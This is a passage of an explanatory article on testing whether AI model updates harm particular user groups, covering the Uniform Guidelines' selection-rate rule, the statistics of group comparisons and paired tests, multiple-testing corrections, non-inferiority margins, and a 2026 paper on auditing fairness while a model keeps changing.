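The rule limits relative gaps in favourable decisions, not in performance, so it doesn't test any of the three goals. If the same ratio were applied to accuracy, scores of 98% and 90% would pass easily, with a ratio of 0.92, even though the second group's error rate is five times the first's.

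The rule's future is uncertain. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. According to the department's summary, the Guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because unequal outcomes could make an employer liable regardless of its likely intent. The opinion is not a court ruling, and the legal news site Mondaq later noted that the Guidelines were still in the federal rulebook.

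The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies' use of the Guidelines wouldn't change. Even on that schedule, the Guidelines remain in force in December 2026. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers should keep monitoring outcomes because liability for unequal effects would continue without the Guidelines.

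### Comparisons in developers' reports

A developer that publishes results by language has to choose what to compare them with, and the choice can hide whether a model passes an acceptance test. For example, it could report each language's score as a percentage of the English score. In the medical-assistant example, the gap between English and Bengali grows from 33 points in the current version to 34 in candidate W, but Bengali rises from 62.5% to 63.0% of English, which makes it look like slight progress towards equality. Candidate Z does best on this measure, at 97%, because its English score is so low.

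Comparing a new model only with a competitor's can miss a decline from the previous version. If the competitor scores 50% in Bengali and the previous version scored 55%, a new model at 53% looks good even though it is worse than the one Bengali speakers already use. Comparing only with the previous version can show progress in every language without revealing that one of them remains far behind.

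Publishing the raw scores for both versions would let readers apply all three tests. They would also need the number of test questions per language and, ideally, the number on which the two versions differed.

### How chance affects a group test

Suppose each version answers a different set of 500 questions from a group, and each has a true success rate of about 70%. The standard error of the measured change is

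$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{500}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{500}}\approx0.029$$

or 2.9 points. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed will flag only measured drops of more than about 4.8 points. It would catch a true drop of 3 points about 27% of the time and a true drop of 5 points about 53% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true drop would have to be about 7.2 points.

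A rule that blocks a release only after a statistically significant decline is easy to pass with a small test set. If a developer tested 50 questions per group instead of 500, a group's score would have to fall by about 15 points before the drop was likely to be statistically significant.

Chance also makes equal groups look unequal. If 20 groups all have a true success rate of 70% and the developer tests each on 500 questions, the highest and lowest measured scores will differ by about 7.7 points on average, and the lowest will be about 66%. A 5-point gap limit or a 68% floor applied to the raw scores would therefore usually reject a model that serves all 20 groups equally well.

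### Testing both versions on the same questions

Asking both versions the same questions can make the comparison much more precise. Some questions are harder than others, and with separate test sets, one version may get more of the hard ones by luck. In a paired test, only the questions on which the versions differ affect the result. If $b$ questions go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, the change and its standard error are

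$$\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the old version answers 350 of 500 questions correctly. The new version gets 30 of those wrong but 10 others right, so its score falls from 70% to 66%. This 4-point drop is more than three times its standard error of about 1.25 points. If the update had made no real difference, right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes would be equally likely, and the chance of at least 30 of the 40 changes being right-to-wrong would be about 0.1%. If the two versions had been scored on separate test sets, the same drop could easily be due to chance.

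Pairing helps only if the two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. If 120 answers had become wrong and 100 had become right, the drop would again be 4 points, but the standard error would be about 3 points, no better than with separate tests. Language models can vary this much just because they sample their answers at random. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces that noise.

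### Testing many groups

With 20 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$$

if the tests are independent and no group's performance has changed. A developer whose update harmed nobody would therefore fail about two times in three.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group then has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. But with separate test sets of 500 questions, a drop must now exceed about 8.1 points to count. The chance of catching a true 5-point drop falls from 53% to 14%, which is another reason to use paired tests.

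The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The tester ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a drop at least as large as the measured one if nothing had changed), finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/20$, and flags the first $k$ groups. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007 and all the others exceed 0.05, it flags three groups, while Bonferroni flags one. The procedure suits a first screening, after which the developer can collect more data for the flagged groups. Its usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

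### Who has to prove what

Under all these tests, an update passes unless the data show harm. A regulator could instead require the developer to show that no group lost more than a small margin, as medical researchers do in non-inferiority trials. If the allowed drop is 3 points, a group passes when a pessimistic estimate of its change (the measured change minus 1.645 standard errors) is above −3. Under this rule, a small test set makes passing harder because it increases the standard error.

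If every group has to pass, this test needs no correction for the number of groups, because a model that has lowered a group's true performance by 3 points or more can't get approval unless that group passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. But good models can also fail. Suppose an update changes no group's true performance, but its answers flip between right and wrong on 8% of the questions, as in the first paired example. With 500 questions per group, each group passes about 77% of the time, but all 20 pass less than 1% of the time if the tests are independent. The developer would need about 1,800 questions per group for a 95% chance of approval.

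That may be feasible for Spanish but impossible for a small dialect. A wider margin for small groups would let more releases through, but it would give the least protection to the groups with the least data. Pooling evidence from several releases could help, provided the tester compares each one with the same reference.

### Audits when the model keeps changing

An audit can take months, and the developer may update the model during that time. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies what an auditor can conclude in that case. The auditor receives examples labelled by the current model, whose inner workings are unknown, and a description of the models the developer might switch to. The auditor must estimate the current model's fairness and find possible updates that would preserve it.

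An earlier approach required the updated model to give the same answers on the audit examples. Ajarra and Basu object that this is too restrictive, because enough examples to pin down the model's fairness in that way would also pin down the model, leaving the owner almost no room to improve it. They require only that the fairness value stay the same, and they distinguish two kinds of audit:

- A weak audit finds one permitted update whose fairness value matches the current model's as closely as possible, to within a chosen error.
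- A strong audit finds all the permitted updates that match, and leaves out those that don't.

The paper proves that both kinds of audit are possible when the owner has a finite list of candidate updates. For some infinite classes of very flexible models, no fixed number of examples is enough even for a weak audit. The paper also introduces a measure of a class's complexity, the SP dimension, to describe how many examples a weak audit needs.

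A standard bound on sampling error, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an idea of the numbers for a finite list. To estimate the gap between two groups' selection rates to within $\varepsilon$ for all of $M$ candidate models at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4M}{\delta}$$

examples from each group. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, that is about 4,800 for 5 candidates and 9,000 for 1,000 candidates. Adding candidates is cheap because the auditor can reuse the same examples. But this calculation requires the candidates to exist before the auditor draws the examples. If the owner sees the examples first and fine-tunes a new model to do well on them, the guarantee no longer holds.

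An update can also preserve a fairness value while harming a group. Ajarra and Basu mainly analyse statistical parity, the absolute difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The difference is 20 points whether a model selects 60% of men and 40% of women, 40% of men and 60% of women, or 30% of men and 10% of women. An update could therefore reverse the gap or cut both groups' rates without changing the audited value.

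The framework also covers prediction error, which is closer to group performance. To check the no-harm condition, an auditor could estimate the error for each group separately and accept any update that raises no group's error.
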